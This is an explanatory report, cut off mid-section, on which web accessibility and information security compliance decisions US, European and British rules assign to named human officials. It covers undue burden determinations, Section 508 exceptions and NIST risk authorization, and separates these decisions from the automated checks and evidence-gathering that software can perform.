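# Which compliance and accessibility decisions must stay with accountable human officials

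## What separates a check, a conformance claim and an official decision?

Web accessibility means building websites and mobile apps so that disabled people can use them. A blind person may use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text and announces each button and field. Someone who cannot hold a mouse may use a keyboard or voice commands. Whether the page works for them depends largely on how its developers wrote the code. In the United States, federal agencies and state and local governments must by law make their digital services accessible, and public bodies in Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia have similar duties.

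Meeting such a duty takes a lot of testing and paperwork, and software now does a growing share of both. Programs scan pages for errors, collect evidence and draft reports, increasingly with the help of AI models. The same shift has happened in information security. But some steps are formal decisions that law or policy assigns to a particular person. For example, the head of a city government decides whether to excuse a service from an accessibility requirement, and a federal official decides whether to accept the security risk of a computer system.

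### One form, five steps

Suppose a city of 120,000 people collects water bill payments through an online form it licenses from a vendor. Residents enter an account number, a card number and an amount. The developers didn't give the card-number field a name in the code, so a screen reader announces only a text box, and a blind resident has to guess what to enter.

A check tests one item against one requirement. A finding is the recorded result of that check and the evidence for it. A conformance claim is a vendor's or site owner's statement that a product meets a technical standard. A determination is a formal decision with legal effect that an official makes under a power given by law or policy. For this form, it would be a decision that repairing or replacing it is an undue burden, meaning difficulty or expense great enough, given the city's resources, to excuse full conformance. The head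 of the city government, or a designee to whom the head has formally delegated the power, makes that decision.

| Step | Who acts | On the payment form | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Regulators and the standards body, then whoever writes the city's contract | Software must be able to read the name of every field | The city tests against the wrong standard, and every later result inherits the mistake |
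| Check | Scanning software or a human tester | A scanner looks for a name on the card-number field | A false pass leaves the barrier in place; a false alarm wastes a developer's time |
| Finding | The tester, or the software that logs the result | "Fail", with the page, the code, the date and the method | Nobody can reproduce the result, so nobody can properly fix or dispute it |
| Conformance claim | The vendor writes it; the accessibility program manager has to verify it | The vendor's report states that the form meets the standard | The city buys or keeps a form that some residents cannot use |
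| Determination | The head of the city government or a designee | A signed statement that repair would be an undue burden | Residents go without access that the city owed them, until someone complains or sues |

Suppose the developers had named the field "field7". A scanner that checks only whether a name is present would pass it, even though the name would not help the blind resident. A person has to judge whether the name describes the field. The General Services Administration (2026) tells federal agencies in *Conduct Information and Communication Technology Accessibility Testing* that automated tools cover only part of the federal accessibility standards, and that some requirements depend so much on context that a human must decide whether a product meets them. A finding is also of little use if another tester cannot reproduce it. The agency wants testers to follow a repeatable method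 with approved tools, and suggests that employers set qualifications for them, such as the Department of Homeland Security's Trusted Tester certificate.

Vendors usually make their claims in an accessibility conformance report, which states how far a product meets each requirement. The General Services Administration says expert review of these reports gives some insight, but it wants comprehensive testing to validate them, partly because vendors may not fully understand the requirements. If a vendor changes its payment form in March, a report from January no longer describes the current product, so the General Services Administration also asks agencies, in the same guidance, how they monitor conformance after a component changes. In a federal agency, a Section 508 program manager, named for the law, oversees this work. A city would give similar work to its own accessibility staff.

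Checks, findings and conformance claims describe the form, so anyone who has the form can test them again. A determination changes what the city owes its residents. Inspecting the form again can't show whether the determination was right, because that depends on the city's money, its staff and what else it has to pay for.

### WCAG and its conformance rule

Most accessibility laws use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) as the standard for websites. WCAG is published by the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web. Its testable core is a list of success criteria, each a requirement that a page either meets or fails. One criterion requires a text alternative for images that carry information. Another requires enough contrast between text and background, at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. The card-number field fails "Name, Role, Value", which requires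 that software be able to read the name and type of every control.

Each criterion has a level, from A (the most basic) through AA to AAA (the most demanding), and the levels are cumulative. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024), the federal rule on state and local government websites, explains in a note that conformance at Level AA requires meeting both the Level A and Level AA criteria, along with a set of conformance requirements. WCAG 2.1, the version the Department chose, has 50 criteria at these two levels. The conformance requirements determine, among other things, what the criteria apply to. Conformance applies to whole pages, so a city cannot exclude part of a page. When several pages make up one process, all of them must conform. For example, a payment process does not conform if the card page fails, even if the account and confirmation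 pages meet every requirement.

A page automatically meets any criterion that doesn't apply to its content, such as a captions criterion when the page has no video. Every applicable criterion must be met, so one sound failed check shows that a form does not conform, while passed checks show that it conforms only if together they cover every applicable criterion on every page of the process. A scanner report with no errors shows only that the form is free of the errors the scanner can detect. A score such as "98 percent accessible" has no standing under WCAG, because a form that meets 49 of the 50 criteria does not conform. The one failure may stop a blind resident from paying her bill.

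### The two American laws

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their information technology accessible to disabled employees and disabled members of the public. It covers technology that agencies buy as well as build, which gives vendors a commercial reason to produce conformance reports. Its technical standards incorporate WCAG 2.0, an older version, at Level AA. According to the General Services Administration, every product needs comprehensive conformance testing, whether it is off-the-shelf, open-source or built in-house. Agencies can rely on certain exceptions, some of which need an official's decision.

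Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 bars state and local governments from excluding people from their services, programs or activities, or denying them the benefits, because of a disability. The Department of Justice has long held that this duty extends to services on the web, but it did not set a technical standard until April 2024, when it chose WCAG 2.1 Level AA. The department's rule applies the standard to content that a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". The city is therefore as responsible for the vendor's payment form as it would be for one it built itself. Mondaq's *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Digital Accessibility Deadlines By One Year*, a law-firm alert, lists online forms and payment portals as covered.

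Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until April 24, 2026 to meet the standard, while special districts, such as water authorities, and smaller governments had until April 26, 2027. On April 20, 2026, the Department postponed both deadlines in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public is invited to comment. The larger governments now have until April 26, 2027, and special districts and smaller governments have until April 26, 2028.

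The Department of Justice wrote that it had overestimated what governments could manage in staffing and technology, and that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so more of the work falls to people. It based its case for delay on its own observations and on letters from a Congressman, school and university associations and a small-business office, which are weaker evidence than test results would have been. Accessibility organizations had written to the government with the opposite view. In their experience, developers can make even complex learning software accessible, especially if they plan for it from the start.

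The Department also complained about the web pages that accompany the standard. The 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 is fixed, but it links to explanatory pages that change, some of those links lead on to material about WCAG 2.2, and the 2018 text's own web page has a banner marking it as outdated. A tester who followed those links in good faith could check the city's form against the wrong version. The Department also argued that the changing pages alter the requirements themselves, which is hard to reconcile with its own rule, since that rule incorporates only the 2018 text.

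The new dates have held so far, and Nordqvist (2026) still gave them in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software*, dated November 28, 2026, but they face two opposing challenges. On May 21, 2026, the National Federation of the Blind (2026) sued the Department in federal court in Maryland, along with the Department of Health and Human Services, which had postponed a parallel rule for bodies that receive its funding. MeriTalk's *Lawsuit Challenges Delay of Federal Web Accessibility Protections* reports that the Federation argues the agencies broke the law by acting without public notice or input, and that it wants the court to restore the original deadlines. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Recommends That DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments* (2026) argues on behalf of small governments that the Department never had the authority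 to issue the 2024 rule and should use the extra year to withdraw it. The Department intends to consider new rulemaking on the substance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ Extends Compliance Deadlines for State and Local Government Web and App* (2024), a law-firm post that has since been updated.

### Conformance is not compliance

Conformance means meeting every applicable requirement of a technical standard. Compliance means meeting a legal duty, which may require more than the standard or allow exceptions to it. The delay postponed a technical standard but left the legal duty in force. A blind resident who cannot pay her water bill online today can bring a claim under the general terms of Title II, and Mondaq expects private plaintiffs to do so before the new dates arrive.

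A nonconforming page can be lawful because the Department of Justice rule exempts five kinds of content from the standard: archived web content, older electronic documents that people no longer need in order to use a service, posts by third parties who have no arrangement with the government, password-protected documents about a particular person or account, and old social media posts. For example, if the city publishes each resident's water bill as a password-protected PDF, the PDF is exempt, but the form for paying it must conform. A resident with low vision may still ask for a version of the bill that she can read, and the city may have to supply one under its older duty to communicate effectively with disabled people.

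Other provisions of the rule call for more judgement. A city may use a different design if it can show that the result is at least substantially equivalent in accessibility and usability. It may leave a fault unfixed if it can show that the effect on access is so minimal that disabled people can carry out the same transactions with substantially equivalent timeliness, privacy, independence and ease of use. Grey text with a contrast of 4.4 to 1, just under the required 4.5, might qualify, but the unnamed card-number field almost certainly would not, even though a scanner could report each as one failed criterion. The city also need not conform to the extent that doing so would impose an undue burden or cause a fundamental alteration, which is a change to the basic nature of the service.

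A conforming page can also be unusable. If the vendor repairs the form so that it meets all 50 criteria, but the form asks for a "service premises identifier" and explains the phrase in dense official prose, a resident with an intellectual disability may give up on it. WCAG has a criterion on reading level, but it is at Level AAA, which Title II does not require. Whether the city then owes the resident some other help depends on its general duties under the ADA, and a conformance report cannot settle that.

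Usability doesn't prove conformance either. The General Services Administration warns that screen readers and similar tools often compensate for faulty code, so a tester who completes the payment with one may miss a real failure. It recommends testing with disabled users in addition to conformance testing, because the two measure different things.

### What accountability means

Here, a person is accountable for a decision if they have the power to make it, have a duty to give reasons for it, and are subject to review by someone who can overturn it or impose consequences. Most of those who work on the payment form don't meet at least one of these conditions. A tester must justify a finding but cannot excuse the city from repairing the fault. The vendor may face a claim for breach of contract if its report is false, but it cannot decide what the city owes residents. The program manager may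 understand the form best but lacks the power to make the decision unless the head of the government has formally delegated it. Scanning software can generate reasons, but it holds no office and nobody can hold it accountable for them.

The city's head or designee meets all three conditions. According to the Department of Justice, that person must consider all the resources available for funding and operating the service before concluding that conformance would be an undue burden or a fundamental alteration, and must give the reasons in writing. This analysis takes enough work that the Department counted the time governments would save on it among the benefits of postponing the dates. Courts can review the decision because Title II lets private individuals sue. A judge can order the city to change the form and to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Both orders fall on the city, so the official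 mostly risks having the decision overturned and having to explain it.

Few residents will go to court over a water bill, so review then depends on whether anyone handles their complaints. Farmington Voice's *Most States Progress on Website Accessibility, But Gaps Remain* reports a 2026 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers in which only half of the states had a formal process for investigating accessibility complaints. Another 17 percent relied on informal or ad hoc procedures.

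## Which accessibility decisions does the law give to a named official?

If the city wants to leave its water bill form unrepaired because of the cost, it has to rely on section 35.204 of the Department of Justice's rule (eCFR, *§ 35.204 Duties*). The section allows two excuses: undue financial and administrative burdens, and a fundamental alteration of the service. Local officials may already know these terms, because the Department has used them in ADA regulations since 1991, for example in the rule on communicating with disabled people (eCFR, *§ 35.164 Duties*). A nearly identical provision covers organizations that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (CustomsMobile, *§ 84.81*).

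### The Title II decision

City staff will often be the first to think that a repair is too expensive. Under the rule, their belief does not excuse the city from making it. If a blind resident sues, the city must prove that the repair would be an undue burden, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Some commenters on the draft rule asked who counts as the head of a public body, and worried that requiring a decision from the head or a designee would be onerous. The Department of Justice acknowledged that the right official is hard to identify because government structures vary. It repeated the minimum standard from its older guidance, that the decision must come from a high-level official, "no lower than a Department head", with budget authority and responsibility for spending decisions. This minimum is the Department's interpretation and does not appear in section 35.204.

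The city manager could therefore designate the finance director or the head of the water department to decide about the payment form. The accessibility coordinator would not qualify without that rank and budget authority. This minimum makes sense because the decision depends on whether money could come from somewhere else, which someone who cannot move money would struggle to judge. Section 35.204 does not address whether a designee could be software, so that depends on the general law of delegation.

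Before deciding, the official must consider all the resources available to the service. For the payment form, these would include the web team's maintenance budget, the water charges that residents pay, and probably any reserves or grants that the city could spend on billing. The Department of Justice declined to list the factors an official should weigh, although its rule for private businesses has such a list. ILRU's *Public Accommodations*, which reprints that rule, lists the nature and cost of the work, the money and staff at the site, and the finances of any parent company, among other factors.

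One commenter also asked the Department of Justice to presume that governments need not make documents of 300 pages or more accessible, and another argued that testing websites is itself an undue burden. The Department adopted no presumptions, because whether a burden is undue depends on the public body, the time of the assessment and the facts. Software that sorted documents by page count could help an official find those likely to be expensive to make accessible, but it could not establish that any of them were exempt.

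The Department gives the example of a small town whose annual operating budget may be only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and whose website has an archive of old photographs and handwritten journals. Making the whole archive accessible soon after one resident's request might be an undue burden. But the Department notes that this can change if the town's budget grows or new technology makes the work cheaper. A good AI tool for transcribing old handwriting could therefore leave the town unable to claim an undue burden, even if nobody used AI to make the decision.

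Section 35.204 does not require the city to publish the official's written reasons or send them to affected residents, so a resident may learn them only after she complains. One commenter asked the Department of Justice to also require a description of the inaccessible content, a contact for disabled people who need it, and a plan with dates for fixing it. The Department refused, partly because of the added cost and partly because governments can use the same defenses elsewhere in Title II without taking these steps. It only encourages governments to post an accessibility statement and set up a procedure for handling problems.

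Even after a sound determination, the city must still meet whatever parts of the standard would not cause an undue burden or a fundamental alteration, so that disabled people receive the service "to the maximum extent possible". The Department of Justice expects that most governments claiming an undue burden will be able to conform in part. If replacing the city's billing system would be too expensive but a developer could name the card-number field in an afternoon, the city must have the field named.

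The city might offer to take payments by telephone instead. This would help some residents, but the Department of Justice no longer believes that telephone lines can realistically provide equal access. Callers may have to wait or read out banking details where other people can hear, and some deafblind residents could not use the line at all. An official who excuses the form must therefore also decide what the city will provide instead, and that decision may need as much thought as the first.

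A city can rarely use fundamental alteration as a reason not to make its website accessible. The Department of Justice says that making web content accessible does not generally alter a service fundamentally. It gives the example of an exception in which a county library asks schoolchildren to draw new covers for their favorite books and lets visitors vote online. Changing the drawings so that their lettering meets the contrast requirement would probably alter the contest fundamentally, though the library must still help disabled people take part. Naming the fields on a payment form would not change the payment service.

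The dispute over postponing the rule was partly about how much protection these excuses give. The National Federation of the Blind argued that governments did not need a delay for difficult apps, because the law already excused them from undue burdens. The Department of Justice replied that a government might have to go to court to establish the excuse, and that the department's deadlines had never depended on such defenses. Both points are fair, but the postponement only delays these decisions. Higher Ed Dive's *Colleges get another year to comply with web accessibility deadlines* reports a 2025 survey of about 229 members of a school public relations association, in which 14 percent of respondents said their school districts had completed or nearly completed the necessary updates. That figure is only a rough guide, but many districts may have to decide in 2027 and 2028 which excuses they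 can claim.

### Section 508's six exceptions

*Understanding Section 508 Exceptions* (2025), from the General Services Administration (GSA), explains the six general exceptions to the Section 508 standards, numbered E202.2 to E202.7. Federal agencies may choose not to use these exceptions, and GSA recommends a conforming product whenever one meets the agency's needs, even if an exception applies.

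E202.6 excuses an agency from conforming to the extent that the agency determines conformance would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the technology. To determine whether a burden is undue, the agency must consider whether the difficulty or expense would be significant, given the agency resources available to the program or component that will use the product. The "responsible agency official" must then document in writing why the exception applies and how far it extends. The agency must also give disabled people the information by an alternative means that meets their needs.

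The standards do not specify who the responsible official is. They assign the determination to "an agency" and mention the official only in the documentation requirement. In *Section 508 Exceptions Request and Approval Process* (2025), the General Services Administration interprets the standards as requiring the official to make the decision, and it lets each agency choose that person. This interpretation is safer for accountability because an official who only had to document the decision could claim to have merely recorded what a committee or a computer system had concluded.

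The "best meets" exception, E202.7, applies when no commercially available product fully conforms. The agency must buy the product that best meets the standards while serving its business needs. The responsible official must document the market research, the provisions that no product meets, and the basis for the choice. The agency must provide an alternative means here too. The exception covers only off-the-shelf products, so an agency cannot use it for software it builds or commissions.

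Suppose an agency has to choose between two appointment systems. The first fails two success criteria, and those failures stop keyboard users from saving an appointment. The second fails six, but all six are for slightly weak contrast on pages that few people open. A program can count the failures, and by that count the first system is better. A person who understood how the failures affect users would probably choose the second, and the standards give no rule for weighing one failure against another.

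Title II has no equivalent of the "best meets" exception. A city that cannot find a conforming payment form on the market would generally have to prove an undue burden or a fundamental alteration, so what it asks of vendors before signing a contract matters a great deal. In *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, a commentary for state and local officials, Sims (2026) calls the postponed deadline a tight timeline.

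The table below orders the Section 508 exceptions roughly from those that depend mostly on records to those that depend mostly on judgement.

| Exception | What someone must establish | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy technology (E202.2) | The product was in use by January 18, 2018, met the older standards, and has not changed in relevant ways since | Whether a later change affected the interface or access to information |
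| Maintenance spaces (E202.5) | The controls or status lights are where only service personnel go | Whether other staff also use the space |
| Federal contracts (E202.4) | The contractor bought the product, keeps it, and is the only user | Whether the product is really incidental to the contract |
| National security systems (E202.3) | The system has an intelligence, military or related function that the law lists | Whether the system is critical to a mission or does routine office work |
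| Best meets (E202.7) | No conforming product is for sale, and the chosen one comes closest | How to weigh different failures against business needs |
| Undue burden or fundamental alteration (E202.6) | The difficulty or expense is significant, or conformance would change the nature of the technology | What the agency can reasonably give up, or what is essential to the product |

Records can settle most legacy cases if the agency kept them. An inventory may show when a system went into use, and a change log may show whether anyone has altered it. Someone also needs evidence that the system met the older standards, perhaps a test report from before 2018. The date is ambiguous too, because the General Services Administration's explanation refers to technology that an agency developed or procured before January 18, 2018, while its model questions concern technology in use on or before that day.

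The other exceptions at the top of the table are narrow. The power switch on a router (a device that directs network traffic) in a telephone closet may be exempt, but the software for monitoring the router remotely is not. The software an off-site contractor uses to write a report for an agency may be exempt, but the report must conform. Training material about classified technology might qualify as part of a national security system, but the ordinary training platform that delivers it would not. Software can help collect the facts that these distinctions depend on, but a person still has to describe the system correctly.

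The two guidance pages also differ on how senior the responsible official should be. Under *Understanding Section 508 Exceptions*, the official for a fundamental alteration may be the person who researched the product, and the official for best meets is likely to be the person who led the purchase. For undue burden, the page advises consulting management and agency lawyers. The later model process recommends the agency's chief information officer, its Section 508 program manager or a review board for all three exceptions, and adds the agency head for undue burden and fundamental alteration. The later advice seems better, at least for expensive purchases, because a buyer who certifies that no better product existed is reviewing their own work.

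### From request to expiry

Suppose a federal agency runs a food inspection program with a $2 million annual budget. Inspectors record their visits in custom software that a blind inspector cannot operate with her screen reader. The developer quotes $90,000 to make the software conform. The "best meets" exception does not apply to custom software, so the program office asks for an undue burden exception.

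Under the General Services Administration's model, the program office fills in a request form with the product, the type of exception and the name of the requester. The office also describes how the agency will reduce the harm, for example through another form of access or a planned repair. The form goes to the authorizing official, whom the agency has named to approve exceptions. This official works through a list of decision questions, consults lawyers, accessibility staff or security staff as needed, and approves or denies the request.

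The completed form records the decision, its conditions and its extent, and must include the official's name and signature, the date, an expiry or renewal date, and a tracking number. The signature matters most when a review board has considered the request, because board members can share responsibility so widely that none of them has to defend the result. *E202.6 Undue Burden Exception Request and Authorization Form*, the sample form that accompanies the process, has one signature line for the requester and another for the authorizing official. The requester certifies that the information is accurate, and the official's part records whether the case meets the criteria.

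The agency's Section 508 program office then logs the exception, keeps the documents and reports regularly on how many exceptions exist and whether the promised alternatives are in place. According to *Section 508 Exceptions Request and Approval Process*, an exception should expire or need new approval after 12 to 36 months, though a table on the same page gives 12 to 24 months as typical. The agency should also review the exception every year and reconsider it if a conforming product becomes available. If the inspection program still needs its exception near the expiry date, the office has to submit a new request. The agency should keep records for at least five years after the exception expires.

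This timetable is a model from the General Services Administration that agencies can change, and none of it comes from the Section 508 standards. An agency that never set an expiry date would therefore not necessarily be breaking the rules. Setting one is still good advice, because without it a decision based on this year's budget could excuse the software for a decade.

Agencies can have a single official or central board approve exceptions, which should produce consistent decisions but may cause requests to queue up. They can instead leave approval to program offices, which can decide faster and know their own work better but may apply the policy unevenly. A third option is to build exceptions into the ordinary steps for buying and developing technology. The *Section 508 Exceptions Request and Approval Process* lists support for automation as one benefit of this option. It also lists the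 risks that nobody with accessibility expertise is present when the decision comes up and that exceptions go unnoticed.

The agency still has a duty to the blind inspector after an exception is approved. The standards require it to provide an alternative means of access under the undue burden, fundamental alteration and best meets exceptions. For the other exceptions, the General Services Administration strongly recommends one and warns that Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the older ban on disability discrimination in federal programs, still applies. If the agency proposes that a colleague type in her reports, someone has to ask the inspector whether that works when she visits a plant alone or finishes late in the evening, because a completed "alternative means" box on the form would not show this.

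### What 4.5 percent leaves undecided

The repair would take 4.5 percent of the inspection program's budget ($90,000 divided by $2 million). Software can find the budget figures and do this calculation, but the standards set no percentage at which an expense becomes significant. In its decision questions, the General Services Administration gives the share of the budget as one example of evidence and also asks the official to explain exactly what would be difficult and why.

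Someone must also decide which budget to compare the repair with. The General Services Administration rejects a comparison with software spending alone, because the test covers more than the money set aside for technology. If the program spends $180,000 a year on software, the repair would take half of that. The program's $2 million budget is a better starting point. If $1.7 million of it pays for salaries and rent, managers can move the other $300,000, and the repair would take 30 percent of that. If the program belongs to a component with a $40 million budget, the repair would take about 0.2 percent of the component's budget.

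The standards refer to the resources "available to the program or component", which leaves room to argue over these last three figures. The sample form adds to the confusion by referring to "the entirety of the agency's resources". If the whole agency had $3 billion, the repair would cost 0.003 percent of that, and hardly any request could succeed. The standards are binding, so the official should follow their wording. Someone who fills in the form without checking it against the standards could easily apply the wrong test.

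If the agency expects to use the software for five years, the $90,000 repair costs $18,000 a year, or 0.9 percent of the annual budget. The quote may also cover a dozen faults that vary widely in importance. Suppose $15,000 would fix the two that prevent a screen reader user from submitting a report. Even if the full $90,000 were an undue burden, the smaller repair probably wouldn't be, and the exception should cover only the remaining faults. The official therefore needs the test findings as well as the quote to identify which faults matter most.

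In its cost estimate for the Title II rule, the Department of Justice put average annual costs below 1 percent of revenue for every type and size of public body except small independent community colleges, which came in slightly above. It concluded that the rule would not be unduly burdensome. Those figures are the cost of the whole rule as a share of a public body's total revenue, while the 4.5 percent is the cost of one repair as a share of one program's budget. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 1 percent as a limit and declare the $90,000 excessive.

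An official still has to choose what to give up. The program might be able to pay for the repair by postponing new vehicles, or it might have to leave a part-time inspector's post empty. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether to accept fewer inspections so that a colleague can do her job independently. A reviewer could still test their reasons, for instance by checking whether the vehicles were urgent or whether anyone asked the component for money.

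If the agency tried to avoid the argument by programming a cutoff, such as 4 percent of the program budget, the person who chose that figure would be making the important decision in advance, without knowing about the inspector, the component's money or the $15,000 repair. The standards require an explanation of why and to what extent conformance would be an undue burden, and "the expense exceeded the cutoff" would explain very little.

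### Disproportionate burden in Europe and Britain

European law uses the phrase "disproportionate burden" for a similar excuse. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers public bodies in the European Union, and the European Accessibility Act of 2019 covers many consumer products and services, including online shopping and banking. Britain's accessibility regulations of 2018 put the 2016 directive into UK law and remained in force after Brexit.

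| Law | Who assesses the burden | What they weigh | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Accessibility Directive, Article 5 | The public body | Its size, resources and nature, and the costs and benefits to it against the benefit to disabled people | A national enforcement procedure, for example through an ombudsman |
| European Accessibility Act, Article 14 | The business | Cost compared with its overall costs and its turnover, and the benefit to disabled people | Market surveillance authorities for products, and other national authorities for services |
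| UK public sector regulations of 2018 | The public body | The same factors as the Web Accessibility Directive | The Government Digital Service monitors, and the equality commissions for Great Britain and Northern Ireland enforce |

The most important difference from American law is that the assessment must consider the benefit to disabled people. Under the two public sector laws, this includes how often and for how long people use the website or app. If a public body in France faced the $90,000 repair, the repair would be easier to justify for a form that thousands of people use every week than for a tool that opens twice a year. Section 508's definition of undue burden compares difficulty and expense with resources and does not mention the number of people who would benefit.

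The European Accessibility Act comes closest to a formula. Annex VI requires businesses to compare the net cost of compliance with their overall costs and net turnover, among other criteria. Software could calculate both ratios from company accounts, but the Act sets no level at which either becomes disproportionate. The business still has to judge whether the benefit to disabled customers justifies the cost, and it usually knows much more about the cost than about the benefit.

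Europe is also stricter about some of the reasons for claiming a disproportionate burden. The preamble to the Web Accessibility Directive rules out lack of priority, time or knowledge as valid reasons, so a French town could not claim a disproportionate burden just because its web team had never learned about accessibility. The American position on time is less clear, since the Department of Justice's archive example depends partly on how quickly a town would have to do the work.

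Public bodies in the European Union and Britain must publish an accessibility statement explaining which requirements they have not met because of the burden. A resident can therefore see the claim before deciding whether to challenge it, which section 35.204 does not guarantee. These bodies must also offer an accessible alternative where appropriate. In the European Union, the enforcement procedure must allow for review of the body's assessment.

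A business that relies on the European Accessibility Act's exception generally has to document its assessment, keep the results for five years and notify the national authority, which can ask for a copy and review it. The smallest firms have lighter rules. Service providers are legally required to repeat the assessment at least every five years, and sooner if they change the service or the authority asks. The American model process has a shorter timetable of 12 to 36 months, but an agency may leave that timetable out of its policy.

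### What the rules leave open about AI

Section 35.204, E202.6, E202.7, the two European articles and the British regulations do not mention AI or refer to software as a possible decision-maker. The Department of Justice discussed generative AI when it postponed the Title II deadlines, but only as a way to repair content and as a source of new inaccessible content.

In its model process, the General Services Administration suggests that agencies use a central portal or ticketing system to send reminders before exceptions expire, and workflow software to submit, route and record requests. The process does not address whether an AI model may recommend an answer or draft the official's reasons, so an agency that wants to allow or forbid either has to write its own policy.

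United States law is more specific than European and British law about who is responsible for the decision. Title II gives the decision to the head of a public body or a designee, and Section 508 requires a responsible official to document the basis for it. The European and British provisions place the duty on the public body or business and do not specify who inside it must carry out or sign the assessment. Under these provisions, a town that let a consultant's software write its assessment would still have to defend the result to the regulator, but would not have to name an official who had made the decision.

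## Which other compliance decisions require an official's approval?

Federal security rules are stricter than the accessibility rules about who must decide. The food inspection agency that wants an accessibility exception for its software also needs an authorization to operate. In that authorization, a senior official accepts the security risk that remains after the agency has protected the system. Inspectors should not start using the software until that official has signed it.

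### Accepting a security risk

Under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency works out how much harm a breach of a system could cause, chooses controls (safeguards such as encrypting files or limiting who can log in), puts them in place and assesses whether they work. An official then decides whether the system may operate, and the agency keeps monitoring it. The framework is a guideline, but a White House budget office policy, Circular A-130, requires agencies to follow it.

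Suppose an assessor finds that the inspectors' laptops store unfinished reports without encryption, and the developer needs six months to add it. The system owner, who is responsible for running the software, writes a repair plan with dates and sends it to the authorizing official with the security plan and the assessor's report. The authorizing official can let inspectors use the laptops until then, perhaps on condition that they submit each report the same day, or can keep them on paper forms. A laptop theft could expose a food company's confidential records, but inspectors using paper may visit fewer plants. Software can detect the missing encryption in seconds and an assessor can rate how serious it is, but the authorizing official still has to decide how much risk to accept to keep inspections going.

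According to NIST, the authorizing official is the only person in an organization who can accept this risk. The role belongs to a senior official or executive, who usually oversees the system's budget or runs the work it supports. For federal agencies, NIST calls the role "an inherent U.S. Government function" and reserves it for government personnel, so a contractor cannot hold it. A related NIST control, reprinted in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires the agency to ensure that this official authorizes the system before it begins operating.

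The authorizing official can appoint a designated representative to coordinate the assessment, request missing documents and carry out the other daily work, but the representative may not make or sign the authorization decision. Title II, by contrast, lets the head of a city delegate an entire accessibility decision to a designee. An agency may also have two officials authorize a system jointly if they record how they will share the responsibility.

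NIST allows more flexibility in who gathers the evidence. A control assessor can be an individual, a group or an organization, including an outside firm, and the authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be. Software can also be a system user, which NIST defines as either a person or a process acting on a person's behalf. NIST did not extend the authorizing official's role to software. It probably was not considering AI models for that role in 2018, but its description of the role does not fit software. An agency that wanted software to issue authorizations would need a policy that departs from the framework.

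NIST warns in a footnote that authorizing officials, though senior, may have a narrow view and accept risks to the whole organization without fully understanding them. For example, if the inspection laptops share a network with the agency's laboratories, the inspection program's official could be accepting a risk on the laboratories' behalf. NIST's remedy is the "risk executive", another role for government personnel, in which a person or group compares risks across the organization.

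### Automating the evidence

The paperwork behind these decisions has become a problem. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. Under its older process, a security plan often runs to 800 pages or more. According to FedRAMP (2025), by mid-2024 the program had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for its review.

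In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a process called 20x. Providers now report against Key Security Indicators, which summarize the security capabilities a service should have. FedRAMP requires these reports to be machine-readable and backed by evidence, and wants software to validate them whenever possible.

Suppose one indicator is whether administrators need a second proof of identity to log in. Under the older process, the provider would describe its login policy in several paragraphs, and an assessor would look at it once a year. Under 20x, a program could check every administrator's account each day and log the results in a format that other programs can read. FedRAMP predicted in *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) that software could continuously perform most of the assessment for simple services built for the cloud, as long as providers no longer had to describe each control in prose.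 Those are the easiest cases, and an agency's twenty-year-old payroll system would be much harder to assess this way.

Providers needed no agency sponsor for the first 20x pilot. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)*, any provider of cloud-native software could apply, and successful services received a temporary authorization at the Low level, which is for systems where a breach would do limited harm. An agency must still decide whether to use one of these services, because NIST's description of the authorizing official also covers services from outside providers. If the daily query finds that 3 of 40 administrators can log in with only a password, someone at the inspection agency must decide whether to still store inspection records in the service.

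FedRAMP 20x seems to make the agency's responsibility for the risk decision clearer. Elevate's *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, a consultancy's account of a May 2026 FedRAMP working session, reports that independent assessors validate and verify the evidence but no longer issue pass-or-fail verdicts, and that agencies make the risk decision. Elevate sells help with the process, so its account is a weaker source than FedRAMP's own rules, but it fits NIST's framework.

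NIST also allows ongoing authorization, in which the official relies on a steady flow of monitoring data. The Pentagon calls its version continuous authorization to operate. An official still has to set the terms. For example, the inspection agency's official might let the software run as long as every serious flaw is repaired within 30 days. Monitoring software can count the days and could even suspend the system on day 31, but the official chooses the 30-day limit and decides which flaws count as serious.

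These choices can go out of date. If the agency starts to keep whistleblowers' names in the same software, 30 days may be far too long, even though the monitoring results haven't changed. NIST therefore leaves authorizing officials to decide whether a significant change requires a new authorization. Automating suspension is also safer than automating approval, because inspectors will complain within the hour if the software wrongly shuts them out, while a wrong approval can go unnoticed until someone exploits the flaw.

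### AI plan review and building permits

City governments divide the work in a similar way when they review building plans. An architect submits drawings, reviewers check them against zoning rules and building codes, and the city issues a permit once the plans comply. Many applications arrive incomplete, so some cities now have software check them first. In *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, Sequeira lists Baltimore, Denver and Los Angeles among the large cities with new tools and reports that a new federal housing law provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permitting.

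The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a trial from March to October 2025 that covered houses, townhouses and other small residential buildings. CivCheck uses AI to turn drawings and forms into structured data, then applies fixed rules to that data. The AI might misread a ceiling height, but the rule on minimum heights is the same for every applicant.

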